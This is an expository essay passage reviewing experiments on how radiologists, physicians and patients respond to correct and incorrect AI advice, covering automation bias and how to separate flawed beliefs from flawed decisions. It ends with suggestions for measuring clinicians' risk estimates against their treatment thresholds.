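Underweighting an AI seems to be the opposite of automation bias, which is relying on it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the best-known evidence for automation bias in radiology, an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

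*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment, in which 92 radiologists tended to follow suggestions whether or not they were correct. Neither heat maps nor videos about the pitfalls of AI made much difference. In both experiments, more than a quarter of the suggestions were wrong (after the first ten, in the case of Dratsch and colleagues). This is a much higher error rate than a hospital would knowingly accept, so the figures may not apply to real products. But the commercial program in the breast ultrasound study had a similar, though much smaller, effect. On the 33 lumps it misclassified, the median number of radiologists who decided correctly fell from three out of six to two.

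The mammogram experiments don't separate belief from action. The radiologists answered on the BI-RADS scale, where each category combines a level of suspicion with a recommended next step. A radiologist who moved from "probably benign" to "suspicious" because of a wrong suggestion might have come to believe that the patient had cancer, or she might have thought cancer unlikely but not wanted to be the person who ignored a warning.

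Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and their leading diagnosis was correct less often (76.1% against 90.5%).

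The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but the comparison group received correct advice. If correct advice raises scores, a physician who spotted and ignored every error would still do worse than that group, because she would have had less help. A third group working without the model would have shown how much of the gap came from physicians being misled.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by recording answers before and after the advice. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical sources. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110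 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Chanda and colleagues worry about the effect of citations. When CORA was wrong and physicians had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. Physicians' judgements of the citations may partly reflect whether CORA had already persuaded them, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

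It is also doubtful that these physicians reasoned badly. In the same data, when only one of the two, physician or CORA, was right and a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). Changing one's answer in that situation is reasonable, even though it will sometimes mean giving up a correct one. If the physicians had adopted all of CORA's answers, their accuracy would have been about 87.5%. Doing the same with patients wouldn't be safe, because exam questions come with the relevant facts already selected. Still, a count of the times people followed wrong advice can't show, by itself, that they trusted the adviser too much.

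### Using advice without following it

The studies of wrong advice so far mostly concern diagnoses. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied treatment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every option.

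The AI's advice on these cases was poor. Physicians who always followed its recommended treatment would have chosen one of the best options only 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the 47.1% without advice. Seeing the recommendation made physicians more likely to choose that exact plan (26.8% against 8.0%), whether or not it was good. But when it was poor, many chose a plan one step away, such as one with a little more or less fluid, and these nearby plans were among the best much more often than the recommended one.

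Sorting every decision into "followed" or "ignored" would have hidden this. It resembles Dr Parker's short course of anticoagulants, which neither she nor PE-TER had originally favoured. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation prompted some physicians to reconsider the patient, and seven participants wrote comments to that effect. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". We can't tell from the choice of treatment alone whether the physicians changed their minds about the patient's condition or compromised with the AI.

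### When patients see the disagreement

Patients respond to AI outputs too. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation from 1 to 6 and chose their next test. Average agreement was 4.01 when the radiologist advised less testing than the AI, and about 4.6 otherwise, including when the radiologist advised more testing than the AI.

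It would be easy to conclude that these people trusted the AI more than the radiologist. Their choices suggest otherwise.

| Who saw a medium risk of cancer | Participants who chose an immediate scan |
|---|---|
| **Nobody (radiologist only)** | 37% |
| **Nobody (radiologist and AI agreed)** | 37% |
| **Only the AI** | 52% |
| **Only the radiologist** | 64% |

A warning from either source made participants more likely to want the scan, but the radiologist's had a larger effect. Participants seem to have given some weight to both and leaned towards caution. Those who generally preferred more medical treatment were especially likely to agree with a radiologist who advised more testing, which suggests that attitudes to risk mattered as well as beliefs. Madanay and colleagues didn't ask participants how likely they thought cancer was, so some who chose the scan may have believed the AI, while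 others may have thought it was probably wrong but didn't want to wait six months to find out.

### Telling a failure of belief from a failure of decision

Counting how often doctors override an AI is a start, but it isn't enough to show a hospital why they misuse it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following an AI too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart and form accurate beliefs about them. Suppose two radiologists each overrule a program on 40 scans, and one is right 30 times and the other 10. They overrule it equally often, but the second is worse at telling which of its outputs to doubt.

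For the infection alert, the hospital could ask doctors to write down a baby's risk of infection after the alert and before they decide on treatment. If it asked afterwards, they might choose a figure that justified what they had done. It should also ask each doctor, separately from any particular baby, how high the risk would have to be for her to start antibiotics. Some patterns to look for across many alerts are:

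| Average estimate after an alert | Threshold the doctors give | What they usually do | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | Treat | Belief: they greatly overestimate the risk |
| 3% | 5% | Don't treat | Belief: they discount the alert too heavily |
| 20% | 5% | Don't treat | Decision: they don't act on their own estimate |
| 20% | 25% | Don't treat | Possibly none, but the threshold needs discussion |

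The doctors who write 80% are easy to miss because they make the right decision about the first dose. Their mistake would show when they ordered three-week courses for babies who didn't need them, or told parents that their child was infected. A doctor who writes 20% can also become wrong if the infection rate falls and nobody gives her newer figures.

No single estimate can show that a doctor's beliefs are wrong, since an estimate of 3% may be right for a baby whose sensor has slipped. The hospital should instead check whether her estimates are calibrated, by grouping the babies by estimate and counting the infections in each group. If they are calibrated but she often withholds antibiotics from babies above her own threshold, the hospital should ask why before calling it a failure. The parents may have refused the drugs, or the baby may already have been on them.

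Asking for an estimate may make doctors more careful, so the hospital could try this on recordings of past cases before relying on figures from the ward. The recordings would also allow a more direct test, in which the hospital tells a doctor who withheld antibiotics that one in five babies like this one was infected and asks her to decide again. If she now treats, she had probably underestimated the risk. If she accepts the figure and still withholds the drugs, more evidence of the program's accuracy won't change her decision, and the hospital should ask her about the harms of antibiotics instead.
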